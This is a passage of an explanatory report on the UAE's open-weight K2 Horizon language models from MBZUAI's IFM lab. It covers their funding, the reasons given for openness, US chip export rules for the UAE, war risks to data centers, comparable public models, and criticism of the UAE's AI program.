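IFM's founder, Eric Xing, says openness lets outsiders check and improve the models and shows that the UAE can build its own AI. The models are also cheap compared with the country's other AI projects. At rental prices, pre-training all six would cost an estimated $21–41 million, or about 0.1% of the $30 billion planned for the first phase of a new data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Both the campus and K2 Horizon rely on American chips, so the models are "sovereign" only in a limited sense.

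### Who does what

| Organization | Role | Connection to K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | Public university in Abu Dhabi | Parent of IFM |
| IFM | Research laboratory | Developer |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Government research institute | None as developer; makes the separate Falcon models |
| G42 | AI company leading the new campus | Announced K2 Think V2 jointly with IFM and Cerebras |
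| Core42 | G42's cloud company | Probably hosts the models, through its Compass service |
| MGX | Investment company for AI and chips | None known |

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42 the UAE's "national AI champion".

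G42 and its American partners plan a campus whose computers will be able to draw 5 gigawatts of power. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Khazna, G42's data center company, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj (2026), who reported it on 8 December in *UAE–US AI Campus*. The buildings still have to be tested before normal use.

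### Who pays for IFM, and where are its computers?

The Abu Dhabi government founded MBZUAI, so public money probably pays for much of IFM's work. MBZUAI did not disclose a budget or name any funders when it launched K2 Horizon.

The K2 Team describes the training cluster in detail but does not say where it is or who owns it. IFM shared the machines with other users and copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's S3 storage service. Using S3 does not reveal the cluster's location, because Amazon has data centers in many countries, including the UAE.

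IFM could not have trained the models at Stargate UAE, because its first buildings were not ready at the time. The training location matters because the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE. A cluster in Abu Dhabi would have needed American permission, while one in California would have needed no export license but would have been on American soil.

### The reasons IFM and its partners give

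Xing's first reason is scientific. In MBZUAI's announcement, he argued that progress depends on being able to examine and improve AI, "not simply access it through an API" (a paid online service). IFM has enabled this more for pre-training than for the later stages of training.

His second reason is national. He described the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it", and MBZUAI stressed that national institutions had developed the models.

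The third reason is to give others access. Xing said that AI should be "built with the world, not kept from it". A free license and small models help people who cannot afford a large server or a subscription. Language is a bigger obstacle than cost. IFM's Jais 3 models extend the mainly English K2 Horizon to Arabic, but speakers of Bengali or Swahili would still need to adapt the models themselves.

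Xing also told Reuters, in the report carried by The Express Tribune, that the release should show policymakers and regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". K2 Horizon partly supports this, since it was competitive with some open-weight models in September but well behind the best ones.

G42 has also endorsed open models. When it joined an alliance started by Nvidia in July, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in open models, because people who download a free model need computing power to run it. G42 sells computing power, and Nvidia sells chips.

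### What else the UAE stands to gain

The UAE wants an economy that depends less on oil. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes "enormous bets" on AI as a way to diversify and become a technology hub. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, calls IFM a "primary engine" of this diversification, which seems exaggerated because the laboratory gives its main products away.

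The income is more likely to come from computing. In October, Peng Xiao presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Open models could help by giving G42's customers something to run without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. But the customers could do the same with Chinese or American open-weight models, and K2 Horizon's users could rent computers from someone else.

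Recruitment is a stronger reason to fund IFM in particular. Many AI researchers want to publish their work, and leading companies increasingly stop them from doing so. IFM can let them work on large training runs and publish the results. Its offices in Silicon Valley and Paris also let it hire people who would not move to Abu Dhabi. But MBZUAI does not say how the three offices divided the work, so it is hard to tell how much of the expertise is in the UAE.

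Openness might also bring the UAE diplomatic influence. CSIS describes the UAE as trying to balance its relations with the United States and China. The leading closed models are American and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese, so a government wary of both countries might welcome a third supplier.

The influence would mostly come from reputation, though. A country that hosts a model for others can raise the price or cut off access. Abu Dhabi gives up that power when it publishes weights under Apache 2.0, because users can keep their copies. This may be why another government would trust the models, but it leaves the UAE with little leverage over that government.

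The UAE is also buying from the companies that Xing contrasts with IFM. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi with the government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing investing in OpenAI as part of a $20–30 billion financing round. Funding IFM therefore looks like a hedge rather than a decision to rely on open models.

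### Is K2 Horizon sovereign?

In January, MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign". It did not use the word "sovereign" in its launch announcement for K2 Horizon, although Middle East AI News did. Whether the word fits depends on what the UAE needs to do with the models.

The UAE is largely independent in its use of the current models. It can run K2 Horizon on its own computers, inspect it and change it, and no foreign company can withdraw it. But every other country can do the same, and the UAE could do it with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 or Qwen. By building its own model, the UAE also gains knowledge of the training data and a team that can make another model.

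**Training the next model** requires chips. IFM used Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia InfiniBand network equipment and Intel processors, all from American companies. It needs fairly few chips. By the earlier estimate of 5.9 million GPU-hours, 1,000 H200s could pre-train all six models in about eight months. If the United States stopped new shipments, IFM could keep using a cluster of that size but could not expand it to train a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters.

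IFM relied on American and Chinese teacher models to write training data. The weights of these models are open, so IFM can keep using the copies it has, but it would be worse off if the developers stopped publishing the weights of new models.

Using Chinese teacher models is also politically awkward because, according to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips. Downloading published weights requires no contract with a Chinese company, and Reuters does not say the agreement covers it. But if the United States objected, IFM would have to replace the teacher models behind much of its fine-tuning data.

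### How the UAE gets American chips

American policy has changed several times. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that the Biden administration expanded chip export controls in 2023 but supported Microsoft's partnership with G42 in 2024. G42 removed equipment made by China's Huawei as part of the $1.5 billion deal, according to The Next Web.

A later Biden rule would have capped how many chips the UAE could receive. The Trump administration rescinded it on 13 May 2025, according to a critical account published by the Senate Banking Committee. The US and the UAE agreed on a new framework the same month. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* cites reports that it would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

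Permission to ship the chips took longer. The United States approved exports to G42 in November 2025, according to Fast Company Middle East's *G42 secures US approval for AI chips*. In February 2026, G42 equipped its data centers with monitoring built to American specifications. After a meeting on 26 March, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

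The biggest change came on 10 July, with the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). This rule from the Commerce Department lets some organizations in the UAE receive advanced chips without a license:

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
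| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX | Yes, but the department intends to review applications favorably |
| Other state-owned companies, and contractors and grantees of government agencies | Yes, unless the department approves them individually |

The US rule widens the UAE's access to license exceptions, according to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. It does not make chips and military goods license-free for the whole country, as some press coverage said.

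MBZUAI is not on the list. If the Commerce Department counts a public university as a government agency, MBZUAI can import chips freely. If the department treats it as a grantee, MBZUAI must get a license or apply for approval, which the department should decide on within 30 days under the rule. IFM could also use computers belonging to G42 or an American cloud company.

G42's own access to chips depends on an approval that lapses in April 2027. If it has not become a US company by then, it will have to apply again. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42, the UAE's national AI champion, may therefore have to become a US company to secure its chip supply, which shows how little control the country has over this part of its AI program.

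### War and the data centers

War in the region also puts the chips at risk. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer site. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

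Publishing the weights offers some protection, since an attack on Abu Dhabi would not destroy copies of K2 Horizon stored elsewhere. An attack could still interrupt services that run the models in the UAE or delay the training of a successor.

### Other publicly funded models

| Model | Main developers | License | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B (2023) | TII | Apache 2.0, after TII dropped a royalty | Sample of about 600B tokens of web text |
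| Falcon 180B (2023) | TII | TII's own, with limits on use and hosting | The same sample |
| Jais 13B (2023) | G42's Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | Apache 2.0 | Not published in full |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions | Apache 2.0 | Scripts to rebuild it |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | IFM | Apache 2.0 | Most of IFM's own pre-training data; pipelines for later stages |

Full openness is IFM's policy more than the UAE's. TII first asked commercial users of Falcon 40B for a share of their revenue, then switched to Apache 2.0 within weeks. For the larger Falcon 180B, it went back to its own license, which requires companies to get TII's permission to offer the model as a hosted service. The first Jais had a free license, but outsiders could not repeat its training.

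The closest comparison is Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers also present openness as a public good. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, so the Swiss public knows where the work was done and which institutions were responsible. Alps also uses Nvidia chips. Dependence on American hardware is therefore common in publicly funded AI, although Switzerland, unlike the UAE, has not had to promise to cut its AI ties with China.

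### Criticism of the UAE's AI program

Some critics in Washington fear that American technology could reach China through the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that licenses for G42 were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. The UAE is also the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes.

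Senator Elizabeth Warren also alleged a conflict of interest. She said the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that the administration was now giving his companies favorable treatment. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld. The department praised the UAE's export controls in the rule and noted that an American export control officer works in the country.

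Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the rule would strengthen security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 credited the decision to "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations". G42's removal of Huawei equipment and its new monitoring answer the worry about China more substantially than these statements do, but they do not address Warren's charge.

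The country's surveillance record is a separate concern. In 2016, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor with spyware, and concluded that the UAE government was probably responsible. In 2019, The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati government used the messaging app ToTok to spy on its users. The Associated Press then found that G42 was the registered shareholder of the company behind the app. ToTok's co-founder denied that the app was a spying tool.

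These reports concern the state and G42, not IFM, but they matter here because the government that funds IFM's research also controls security services that could use it. Openness lets outsiders look for political bias in the weights and published data, but they cannot see what a government agency does with its own copy, and the Apache 2.0 license does not forbid using the models for surveillance.

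### Who uses K2 Horizon?

The clearest example of reuse is Jais 3, but IFM built those models itself. Early download counts are weak evidence of later use, and K2 Horizon's availability through hosting companies doesn't show how many businesses have adopted it.

MBZUAI points to its role in government, where it is training 80,000 federal employees as experts in agentic AI. Those employees could become users of a model designed to work as an agent, but MBZUAI does not say they will use K2 Horizon.

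Emirati government agencies may well use American models instead of K2 Horizon. OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi cover public-sector applications. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency in the country to the world's most advanced AI models. K2 Horizon is not currently among the most advanced models.
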